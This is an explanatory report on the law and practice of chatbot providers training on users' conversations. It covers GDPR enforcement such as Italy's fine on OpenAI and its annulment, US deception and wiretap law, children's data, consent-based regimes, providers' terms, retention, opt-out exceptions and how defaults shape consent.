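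A provider also has to tell users about training, and a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling clarified when and from whose point of view that duty is assessed. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's bank resolution authority had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which its privacy notice had not mentioned.

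The court held that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient can realistically identify someone, according to The Next Web's *AI startup micro1 bids $12.5M for Spirit's records*. But the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and a court judges it from that organisation's perspective, not the recipient's. The authority knew whose comments it held, so it should have told those people about Deloitte when it collected the comments. The ruling concerned the separate privacy law for EU institutions, but that law's wording on this point matches the GDPR's.

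Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, applies the ruling to OpenAI's reviewers, who do not see usernames. OpenAI's duty to inform users arose when it collected their conversations, so it doesn't depend on whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. The same reasoning covers a provider that removes names before passing chats to another company for training. If the provider decides to use chats for training only after collecting them, the GDPR requires it to inform users before the training begins.

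### Italy's fine and what became of it

On 2 November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that OpenAI had chosen its legal ground for training too late and fined it €15 million. No other authority has fined a chatbot provider for how it began training. According to the decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It began its assessment of legitimate interests, with outside lawyers, on 11 January 2023, finished a first draft on 24 February, and mentioned legitimate interests in its privacy policy on 14 March.

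OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had begun as a research preview and that the GDPR applied only once people in Europe had discovered it and started using it as a service. The Garante replied that the company's decision to offer a service is what counts, and that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to the whole world from the first day. It concluded that OpenAI could not prove it had identified any legal ground before it began. Constantin reports that €9 million of the fine was for the lack of an adequate legal basis. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests would have been an adequate basis, and sent that question to the Irish authority, which by then supervised OpenAI in Europe.

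The Garante also found that OpenAI had not told users enough. The March 2023 privacy policy listed "improve" among several purposes, alongside providing and maintaining the services. The Garante considered this too generic because readers would not connect improving a service with training a generative AI model on their conversations. OpenAI pointed to a pop-up, present since launch, warning that its trainers might review conversations to improve its systems. The Garante welcomed pop-ups and help pages as additions to a privacy policy, but held that they could not replace it. The policy was available only in English, even to Italian children. The fine also covered missing age checks and OpenAI's failure to carry out an information campaign as ordered and to notify the Garante of a data breach that affected 440 Italian users.

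On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision without considering any of this. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main base in the EU answers to that country's authority for processing that affects people in several countries. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024. The court agreed that the Garante had lawfully opened the case in January 2024, but held that it should have handed the file to the Irish authority a month later (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante argued that it could still punish completed infringements, citing an earlier EDPB opinion on changes of establishment that described the issue as arising "mainly" in continuing infringements. The judge took "mainly" to mean that the opinion also covered completed ones.

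Legal commentators disagree about the judgment. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap when a product launches. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), places the judgment in a consistent line of Italian case law and expects the Irish authority to take up the original allegations. The trade publication PPC Land notes that other European authorities with open cases had already sent their files to the Irish authority. It also quotes the privacy group noyb, which said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had issued against large technology companies.

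Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count leaves out the €5 million fine the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, maker of the companion chatbot Replika. The Garante found that Luka had not properly identified its legal grounds for running the service, and it opened a separate inquiry into training. Neither fine settled whether legitimate interests can justify training on private conversations. The Garante's reading of "improve" no longer binds OpenAI, but no court has rejected it, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the same wording.

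### Public posts in Cologne and Dublin

Courts and authorities have gone further in cases about social media posts. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a summary examination, it accepted legitimate interests as a lawful ground for the training. Meta had told users in advance, let them object and used only posts that anyone could see, and the court was not persuaded that another method would work as well. For sensitive data about third parties, the court drew on the search-engine case and reasoned that the prohibition would take effect once the person concerned asked for removal.

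The Irish authority negotiated with Meta. It asked Meta to pause its plans in June 2024 and let them go ahead in May 2025, after Meta had improved its notices, made its objection form easier to use and added protections such as de-identification. The authority was harsher with X, taking it to the Irish High Court in August 2024 over the training of its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. It complained that many users' posts had been used for training before X offered them a way to refuse. X agreed to stop using posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and made the commitment permanent a month later. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

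These cases favor companies that give notice and an opt-out before training, which is useful guidance for chats too. But they give chatbot providers only limited support, because they involved public posts. The Cologne court relied on that fact, and Ruth's conversation was not public.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 aims to make this ground more secure by stating in the GDPR that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The company would still have to pass the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also create a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. In June 2026 ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome of the Omnibus as open, and in July the EDPB based its draft guidelines on the existing test. A provider gains little by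 waiting for the change, since the EDPB already recommends most of the safeguards in the proposal.

### The United States: keeping promises

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so a company there does not have to choose a lawful ground before it trains a model. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at Berkeley, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Americans therefore have no standardised legal right to opt out of AI training (Briceño, 2025). People in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and South Korea have that right.

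The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal control, a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects her choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that they could break this law if they loosened their data practices, for example by starting to train on customers' data, and disclosed this only by quietly and retroactively changing their terms. It enforced the same principle in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' details, rented those details to marketers, and then rewrote its policy to allow the sharing.

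A provider that promised in 2024 not to train on chats but changes its mind in 2026 can train on new chats after clearly telling users. Asking each user for consent would be safest for the 2024 chats, because users wrote them under the old promise. A provider that promised nothing in 2024 faces much less legal risk. Companies are more readily punished under deception law for breaking a specific promise than a vague one, which gives them a reason to promise as little as possible.

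The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a large company what data it holds about them, have the data corrected or deleted, stop the company from selling it, and limit some uses of sensitive details. It gives them no general right to stop a company from training on the chats they have with its own product. However, the company's use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with that one. This resembles the European test, but the act doesn't require a company to identify a lawful ground first.

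### Wiretap claims over chats, emails and meetings

Most private lawsuits use an older law, California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. It prohibits listening in on or recording confidential communications without everyone's consent, and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. A class of one million people could in theory claim $5 billion, so even a weak claim can be worth settling.

A company can't eavesdrop on a conversation in which it takes part. This protects a provider when a user types directly into its chatbot, but less so when its software listens to two other people. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers of several companies alleged that Google's call-centre software had listened to their calls. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that Google counted as a third party if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as training its models.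 At that stage, the decision did not depend on whether Google had actually done so. On this reading, a supplier is easier to sue if it reserves training rights in a business contract and has a defence if it gives them up. Other judges have asked instead whether the supplier actually used the data for its own purposes.

Several later complaints follow the same pattern:

- *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, alleges that an AI notetaker recorded people in online meetings who had never agreed to it, and that Otter used the recordings to train its models.
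- *Thele v. Google*, filed in November 2025, alleges that an October policy change gave Gemini access by default to users' emails, chats and meetings. According to the complaint, as Briceño reports it, users previously had to switch this access on, and now have to search their settings to switch it off.
- A suit filed against LinkedIn in January 2025 alleged that the company had shared private messages for AI training. LinkedIn denied it, and the plaintiff withdrew the case within days.

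The LinkedIn case shows how hard it is for outsiders to prove that a company trained a model on user data. *Thele* also needs careful reading, because reading an email to summarise it for its owner is different from training on it. Unauthorised access can be enough for a wiretap claim to succeed, even if no model was trained on the messages.

### Children's data

American law is strictest for children under 13. A company that runs a service aimed at them, or knows that a user is that young, must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects the child's personal data. Under a 2025 revision of the FTC's rules, it needs separate consent to disclose the data to another company for AI training. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them.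 Amazon had defended keeping recordings partly as a way to improve Alexa's speech recognition. A Google spokesperson told Briceño that the company does not train AI on Gemini data from registered users under 13.

These protections depend on knowing which users are children. A 12-year-old who gives a false birth date will usually have an adult's settings, and her chats may be used for training. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, criticised OpenAI for inadequate age checks. In Europe, a provider relying on legitimate interests must also give children's interests extra weight. The simplest response is to exclude any account that probably belongs to a child, even if this also excludes some adults' data.

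### Countries that lean on consent

In April 2021, South Korea's privacy authority penalised Scatter Lab for training a chatbot on private conversations. The company's app, Science of Love, analysed the messages couples sent each other on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 people, to develop a chatbot named Lee Luda. The company's privacy policy mentioned the development of new services, but the authority held that this did not amount to consent to training a chatbot, and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, or about $93,000. OpenAI's vague wording later failed in Italy for much the same reason. As with Ruth's father, half of each conversation came from someone who may never have used the app.

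China's privacy law has no general legitimate-interests ground, so companies usually rely on consent. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for AI services that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots. Providers could train on users' interaction data, including their conversations, or on sensitive personal information only if the user had given separate consent or another law allowed it. Providers would have to ask for consent to training on its own, so a user's agreement to the terms as a whole would not be enough. The proposal specifically covers the conversations in which people are most likely to confide, whereas European law classifies data by topic and would treat a lonely person's chat about her evening as ordinary.

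Canada's federal privacy law also relies mainly on consent. According to PPC Land, Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data from users without valid consent from the outset. A global company could follow the European approach of notifying users and letting them opt out, and still not meet the legal requirements in these countries. Asking all users to opt in would be simpler to defend, but it would leave the company with fewer chats to train on.

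| Jurisdiction | Usual ground for training on chats | Is consent required? | Can the user object? | Penalty actually imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Legitimate interests | Not for ordinary data; usually explicit consent for health and other sensitive data | Yes, and authorities favour an opt-out without reasons | €15 million on OpenAI in Italy, annulled in 2026 |
| United States | None needed, but promises bind | From parents of children under 13; from all parties to a recorded conversation in California | No general right | $25 million on Amazon over children's voice recordings |
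| China | Consent | Yes; separate consent under the rules proposed for human-like services | By withdrawing consent | None known |
| South Korea | Consent | Yes, in the Scatter Lab case | Yes | 103.3 million won on Scatter Lab |
| Canada | Consent | Yes | By withdrawing consent | Finding against ChatGPT in 2026; no fine known |

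## Reading the consumer terms clause by clause

The legal grounds in privacy law cover only personal data. A provider also needs permission to copy and use everything else people type, such as code, stories and business plans, and it gets this through the data licence in its terms of service. The licence is often only a sentence or two. Much of what it leaves out is in privacy policies and help pages, which the provider can rewrite separately.

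Ruth lives in Dublin, so if her chatbot is ChatGPT, her contract is with OpenAI Ireland Ltd, under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. An American user's contract is with a Delaware company, under the *Terms of Use* (2026). Both contracts give OpenAI nearly the same permission, but Europeans are better protected when the terms change or something goes wrong.

### One sentence from ChatGPT's terms

The American licence begins, "We may use Content to provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services". The same sentence lets OpenAI use content to comply with the law, enforce its rules and keep its services safe.

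"Content" means whatever the user puts in and whatever the model returns. In Ruth's chat, that is her questions, the photographed letter and both answers. Her thumbs-down falls under a separate clause on feedback. The American terms allow OpenAI to use feedback "without restriction", while the European terms allow it to use feedback only to run, develop and improve its services.

"Provide" and "maintain" cover answering Ruth and fixing faults. Training has to come under "develop" or "improve", but this sentence alone doesn't make that certain. It becomes clear in a later paragraph, where OpenAI lets users opt out of having their content used to train its models. The opt-out would be pointless if the licence did not already include training.

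Read together, the clause and the opt-out let OpenAI train on Ruth's chat unless she refuses, but they don't specify what kind of training. "Improve" could mean fine-tuning the chatbot on her questions, building a misuse classifier, or paying a contractor to work out why the first answer failed. The clause also doesn't distinguish a typed question from an uploaded hospital letter. The terms define "Services" as OpenAI's products for individuals, so on a strict reading OpenAI may not use the chat to improve what it sells to businesses. But a model trained to improve ChatGPT can also answer business customers, so this limit has little effect in practice.

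Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) mentions training in the licence itself, which lets the company use chats to improve its services and develop other products, "including training our models", unless the user opts out. This is clearer than OpenAI's wording, though "other products" could mean any product. Google (2026) lists eight purposes for Gemini data, including personalising its services and measuring performance, and extends all of them to its AI models.

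All three companies still use the word "improve", which the Garante found too generic in OpenAI's 2023 privacy policy, but they now mention AI models or training near it.

### What the licence leaves out

A licence for a photograph usually states where and for how long the buyer may use it, and whether the buyer may sublicense it (let others use it). OpenAI's European terms allow the company to use users' chats worldwide. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's consumer terms set an end date for using chats or mention sublicensing them.

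X, the social network that includes SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok, has a much broader licence. Its terms, in force since 15 January 2026, count prompts and outputs as user content and give X a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use, publish and distribute that content for any purpose, and to sublicense it. CryptoSlate reported the change under the headline *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. The wording does allow this, but in Europe X would still need a legal ground before it published a private chat containing personal data.

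OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to assign their terms, so another company can take their place in the contract. Anthropic may do this "without restriction", while OpenAI limits it to affiliates, subsidiaries and successors. In Europe, OpenAI adds that a transfer will not affect consumers' rights and that a dissatisfied user may leave.

The terms are unclear about what happens to the licence when a user closes her account. The section with the training licence is not on Anthropic's list of sections that survive the end of the contract. On a plain reading, Anthropic would then need some other permission to train on that user's old chats. But the terms also let Anthropic choose whether to delete the material when the contract ends.

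Users keep ownership of what they type, and both companies assign them any rights in the answers, but the licence allows training on the users' text and the answers alike. Users also guarantee that they have all the rights and permissions needed to submit the material. When Ruth uploads the letter, she gives that guarantee about a document that a hospital wrote about her father. Her promise may give the provider a claim against her, but it doesn't relieve the provider of its own duties to her father under the GDPR. Anthropic's terms also require users who violate someone else's rights to cover the company's resulting losses, while OpenAI's terms require this only of businesses.

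If OpenAI trained on an American user's chats after she had opted out, she could recover little under the contract. The terms cap damages, where the law allows, at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. They also send most disputes to individual arbitration, unless she rejects it within 30 days of opening her account, and they rule out class actions. A user in Ireland could go to an Irish court instead.

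### Retention and de-identified copies

OpenAI sets retention periods in its privacy policy rather than in the terms, and it says the policy is not part of the contract. A user whose chats OpenAI kept too long would therefore probably have to rely on privacy or consumer law.

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not remove copies that OpenAI has already de-identified. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to share de-identified data with third parties. The company promises not to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it, but the policy sets no time limit on keeping these copies.

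Anthropic publishes more precise periods. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which announced training on consumer chats, contrasts five years' retention for users who allow training with 30 days for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, though the announcement makes it sound as if chats expire after a month. If the user never deletes the chat, Anthropic keeps it for as long as "reasonably necessary".

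Suppose Ruth had used Claude on 1 December 2026 with training switched on, pressed thumbs-down, and deleted the chat on 10 December. The chat would disappear from her history at once and from Anthropic's main storage by 9 January 2027. Anthropic could keep the copy attached to her thumbs-down until December 2031. If its automated systems had also flagged the chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic could keep the text until December 2028 and the safety scores until December 2033.

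Anthropic also promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, even though it may hold a de-identified copy for training. It can keep that promise only if it can still match the copy to the chat. The copy would then be coded rather than anonymous, and probably still personal data while Anthropic holds it. OpenAI avoids this problem by making no such promise for copies it has separated from the account. Separately, Anthropic may keep de-identified data for research or statistics beyond the five years.

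Google (2026) states that the Gemini activity settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. A user who refuses training may therefore still contribute to those improvements. That user's privacy then depends on how well Google anonymises the chats, which is difficult when the events described could identify someone without a name.

A court order can override even a firm deletion date. A judge in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI required the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI said it was complying while it challenged the order.

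### What an opt-out does not cover

*Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026) says that once users turn off ChatGPT's training setting, OpenAI no longer has permission to train on their chats. But the providers' own pages list several exceptions.

The most common exception to an opt-out is feedback. If a user who has opted out rates one answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google and Anthropic have similar rules. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company unlinks feedback from the user's ID and does not combine it with her other chats. It also leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless she has copied their contents into the chat.

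Anthropic's exception for safety reviews differs between its help page and its consumer terms. On the help page, Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve how it detects violations and enforces its rules, including by training models for its own safety team. Under the consumer terms, it "will" use them for model training to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research". Safety research could include work on Claude itself. Anthropic's earlier terms had the same narrow wording as the help page, so Anthropic appears to have widened the contract without updating the help page. Users who read only the help page will expect less use of their chats than they have agreed to.

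Classifiers can flag many harmless chats, so this exception can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A nurse who asks about overdoses could have her chat flagged and used for training even though she opted out.

OpenAI makes a further exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity. In *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reserves the right to train on sessions in one of these programmes, Daybreak, even when the user has turned training off. It says this strengthens its safeguards against cyber misuse. The purpose is reasonable, but these users are especially likely to be handling confidential security flaws.

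Some products also have separate settings. Turning off training in ChatGPT does not change the setting for full coding environments in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ChatGPT's voice mode also has its own control. If a user isn't signed in, the choice applies only to the browser she is using.

OpenAI applies a user's opt-out to new conversations, while Anthropic also stops using older ones for future training. If a Claude user allows training and then resumes an old chat, Anthropic can train on that chat too. The surest way to keep a conversation out of training is to start it in a mode that excludes it, which OpenAI calls Temporary Chat and Anthropic calls Incognito. A Temporary Chat loses this protection if the user saves it.

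### Changes users may not notice

OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that "materially adversely impact" users. Other changes take effect as soon as it posts them, and OpenAI initially decides which kind a change is. In Europe, changes apply only going forward. Anthropic may revise its consumer terms at its discretion, and anyone who keeps using Claude after Anthropic posts a new version has agreed to that version.

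Anthropic did more than this when it reversed its position on training. Its earlier terms ruled out training on users' private material except after feedback or a safety flag, while the current ones allow it unless the user opts out. Anthropic notified existing users and, after 8 October 2025, required them to make a choice before they could keep using Claude. Its running log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), records the new training choice and the five-year retention period, but not the wider safety exception, which is in the terms rather than the privacy policy. In the July 2026 entry, Anthropic assures users that they can control whether their conversations improve its models, without mentioning the exceptions.

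Help pages can change with even less notice. King and colleagues observed that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not when they update or issue a secondary document. OpenAI has published two pages titled "How your data is used to improve model performance". The later version, in the help centre, mentions that a rating overrides the opt-out, but the version on the main website, dated March 2026, does not. Someone who followed the main website's instructions could later press thumbs-down without realising that this made the conversation available for training.

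### What the Stanford study found

King and colleagues give the most systematic account of these documents. They chose six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and by some estimates held nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They collected 28 documents by starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening a new account to find the documents a new user would see.

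The researchers labelled the passages by hand because they considered language models too unreliable for the task. A second team member reviewed each person's work. Most of the categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which requires a privacy policy to describe a company's practices comprehensively. The researchers took others from the GDPR and added new ones for AI training.

The study's main finding is that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default. For Amazon, the evidence is a notice in its Nova chatbot, where the company warned that it might review and keep users' interactions, including files and images, to improve its services, "including AI models". But the study's summary table marks Amazon's default as "Not Specified". Kantrowitz named the same six companies in March 2026, but he relied partly on an interview with King and gave opt-out instructions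 for only three of the chatbots.

King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. For OpenAI, this seems to mean until the user deletes them. Meta gave no fixed period and kept information for as long as it needed it for its products, legal duties or other interests. The study also found that all six companies seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

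The study's finding on children is weaker than it looks. It concludes that four of the six companies appear to train on minors' chats, but only Google said that it did, and only for teenagers who opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not address the question. The researchers inferred that these companies probably train on minors' chats because they accept users from 13 and announce no special treatment for them. The suspicion is reasonable, but the companies' silence is not evidence of what they do. The study's text and table also contradict each other on whether Amazon allows teenagers. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18.

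The text and tables also disagree about Google. According to the text, Google offers no clear way to opt out and may train on uploaded images, while the tables show the opposite on both points. Anyone citing the study on a particular company should check that company's policy.

The researchers question whether a company meets California's requirement for a comprehensive policy if it discloses important practices only in secondary documents, such as Google's Gemini notice or OpenAI's help articles. Besides chats, Microsoft trained on data from Bing, MSN and people's interactions with ads, and Meta trained on posts, photos and captions, though not private messages.

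The study compares what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Microsoft looks more careful than the others partly because it lists the personal details it removes, but another company might remove just as much without publishing a list.

### Six companies compared

The entries for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are from the Stanford study and may be out of date. The others draw mainly on the companies' own pages from 2025 and 2026.

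| Company | Default for consumer chats | Way to refuse | Retention | Human review | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use the privacy portal | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days; longer for safety, legal reasons or de-identified copies | Yes, including to improve models | From 13, with a parent's permission; parents can manage training on linked accounts |
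| Anthropic | Training unless the user opts out; new users choose at sign-up | Privacy settings | Up to 30 days after deletion; de-identified training copies up to 5 years; flagged chats up to 2 years | Safety review of flagged chats | Adults only |
| Google | Training on | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months unless the user changes it; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Yes, and still possible with Keep Activity off | Training on 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in (May 2025) |
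| Meta (May 2025) | Training on | No clear route | No fixed limit | Yes, according to contract workers | From 13; no separate training rule stated |
| Microsoft (May 2025) | Training on | Opt-out available | Not indefinite for ordinary chats | Not specified | Allowed, but no training on signed-in under-18s |
| Amazon (May 2025) | Training on, according to the Nova notice | Not specified | Indefinite | Chats "may be reviewed" | Study contradicts itself |

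According to Terms.Law (2026), an automated summary of companies' terms, Google keeps chats for 72 hours even when a user has opted out of training by turning off Keep Activity.

### Writing a narrower clause

A provider could put most of what Ruth needs to know in the contract itself:

> We train our language models on the text of your chats unless you turn training off in Settings. We do not train on files or photos you upload. We keep training copies for one year, remove your account details from them, and do not give them to other companies. Rating an answer does not change your choice.

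This is shorter than many help articles, and each sentence specifies something that "improve our services" leaves open. It also binds the provider. If its researchers later want photographs, the company has to change the contract and tell users. If an engineer forgets to erase the copies after a year, the company has broken a specific promise, the kind American deception law punishes most readily. A provider that cannot commit to a clause like this should first find out why. It may need more data than the clause allows, or may not yet know what its engineers do with the chats.

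## Asking users: defaults, notices and real agreement

Most users never read the data licence, however well the company words it. They see a pop-up, a sign-up screen or a switch in the settings, often with an option already selected. Whether a company can fairly say its users agreed to training depends largely on what these screens show.

### What agreement requires

A user's agreement means little unless she knows that the company will train a model on her chats. She should agree specifically to that purpose rather than to a package of new terms. She should also be able to refuse without losing the service, and to change her mind later. European law sets similar conditions for consent, but they are a fair test for any company that says its users chose to take part, whichever legal ground it relies on.

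Users' chance to change their minds is always limited. Datenschutz Hamburg, the city's data protection authority, told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a later objection affects only future training. The EDPB's suggested waiting period between collecting chats and training on them is therefore more valuable.

Companies commonly use one of four ways to get users' answers about training on their conversations. They can use opt-in or opt-out, require users to choose before they continue, or pay them.

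| Method | Does the user know? | Is the purpose specific? | Is the choice free? | Can she go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Probably, because she has to act | Depends on the wording | Yes, if the service works equally well without it | Yes, for future training |
| Opt-out | Often not | Depends on the wording | Only if she knows about the setting | Yes, but the company may already have trained on earlier chats |
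| Forced choice | She sees the question but may not read it | No, if the same button also accepts other terms | Yes, if neither answer is preset and both keep the service | Yes, if the setting stays available |
| Payment | Probably, because she has an offer to weigh | Depends on the contract | Doubtful, if she can't afford the private version | Yes, but she may lose the benefit |

For the choice to be free, the product must also keep working for people who refuse. GitHub promises that Copilot users who opt out will keep all its AI features. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), a study of users' posts, found users who reported faults after opting out of data collection and felt that this put pressure on them.

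WildChat set a precedent for payment by giving volunteers free access to ChatGPT in return for their conversations. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users what they would trade for a chatbot subscription worth $200 a month. On a scale from 0 (unwilling) to 100 (willing), they averaged 61 for giving access to their chat history and 25 for their email. But the average for chat history was 63 when the only reward was more personalised answers, so the subscription did not make users more willing to share it. The question was also about access, and users who let a chatbot read their old chats have not agreed to let it train on them.

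### Anthropic's change of August 2025

King and colleagues record that Anthropic's privacy policy used to allow training on consumers' chats only if they had "explicitly opted in", with exceptions for feedback and safety reviews. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced a new rule for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions in Claude Code. Business, government and education customers kept their existing terms.

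New users would choose while signing up. Existing users got a pop-up and could put off answering until a deadline, which was 28 September in early reports and 8 October in the later version of Anthropic's announcement. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The new rule covered only chats a user started or resumed after accepting it. If she allowed training, Anthropic could keep those chats for five years, and if she refused, the 30-day period still applied.

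The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* includes a screenshot of the pop-up. It has a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" and a small switch that allows training. The switch is already on and sits next to a sentence beginning "You can help". A user who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch accepted the new terms, allowed training and agreed to the five-year retention period.

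Anthropic described this change as "giving users the choice". King and colleagues call it a switch to "opt-out by default", although a footnote in their paper reverses the direction of the switch. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, an article about their study, uses similar wording and calls the change "quiet".

The pop-up partly supports Anthropic's description, since everyone who kept using Claude had to answer it and those who refused training could keep using Claude. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reported that Anthropic would not turn on collection automatically. That is correct for people who ignored the pop-up. The Decoder is wrong to suggest that anyone who had not opted out by the deadline would be allowing training because, according to Anthropic, they couldn't continue using Claude until they made a selection. Anthropic also told users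 about the change directly, through the pop-up and, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), by email.

But the answer was preset to yes, so users in a hurry agreed by default. King and colleagues' label therefore better describes what happened to inattentive users, while Anthropic's describes what attentive users could do. The design is most accurately called a forced choice with a preset answer.

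The design did well on free choice and let users change the setting later. It did badly on asking consent for a specific purpose, because the same button accepted a contract and allowed training. The switch also tied training to retention, so a user who was happy for Claude to learn from her chats but wanted Anthropic to delete them after 30 days could not choose that.

The Decoder argues that the pop-up was unlawful in Europe because a preset switch is not valid consent. That objection applies only if Anthropic relies on consent, but Wheeler reports that the revised policy cites a "legitimate interest".

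Anthropic could have offered two buttons of the same size, one for yes and one for no, with neither selected. This would have been no harder to build, and Anthropic would have learned how many of its users wanted to take part.

### How many people change a preset choice

Defaults matter because most people leave them alone. In an experiment reported in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, and about 96% agreed to the same offer when they had to tick a box to say no.

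There is little direct evidence about chatbots, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish how many users refuse training. Cursor is a partial exception. By May 2025 it had stated that 50% of its users had turned on privacy mode, which limits how long Cursor keeps their code and prevents training on it (Willison, 2025). However, Cursor turns this mode on by default for team members, so the figure includes people who never made a choice. Programmers also have an unusually good reason to look for such a setting, since their code often belongs to their employer.

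*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often ordinary users use privacy controls. Among participants asked about the training opt-out, 14% had used it for emotional conversations with a chatbot, while 46% of those asked about deleting a conversation had done so. Deletion is easier to understand, and people can see the chat disappear.

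The same study found that participants were significantly less willing to use a chatbot that offered a training opt-out than one that offered ways to delete data. Some didn't understand the option, and others spoke of betrayal. People who see an opt-out learn that the company trains on their chats, which many of them had not known. A product team that tests a prominent question against a hidden switch may therefore find that the question drives users away, and conclude that it is bad design.

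### What users know and want

The best figures on what users know come from Britain. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 adults in June and July 2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these users, 35.8% knew that their chats could be used to improve a model, 53.8% did not know this, and 10.5% believed that their chats were not used this way. Asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% were unsure and 14.1% knew that they could.

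About 70% of these people had a university degree, so lack of education is unlikely to explain the result. More people may know about training now, after two years of news coverage. But in the summer of 2024, at most about one regular user in seven could have deliberately opted out, because the rest did not know they could.

ChatGPT's setting for training on conversations is called "Improve the model for everyone", and it is hard to tell from that name that switching it off keeps a medical question out of a training set. One user in the study of posts complained that an earlier name had at least mentioned model training, and that the guides still used the old name. King and colleagues see the current wording as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing.

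Notices often fail to reach people too. The privacy group noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany about the company's plan to train on their public posts. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered hearing from Meta, compared with 48% of those over 60. Since 73% had heard of the plan, many probably learned of it elsewhere, such as from the news. A smaller company making the same change would get much less press coverage.

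Only 7% of those surveyed wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. The result calls for some caution because noyb was considering a class action against Meta at the time, and many of the other 93% may not have cared either way. The survey was about social media posts, and people have more reason to be protective of private chats. Even so, a company has little evidence for assuming that most of its users would agree to training on their data.

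### One hundred million users

If a chatbot has 100 million users and 10% of them ever change the training setting, the training group will include 90 million people when training is on by default and 10 million when it is off. The default makes the group nine times as large, even though the same share of users change the setting in both cases.

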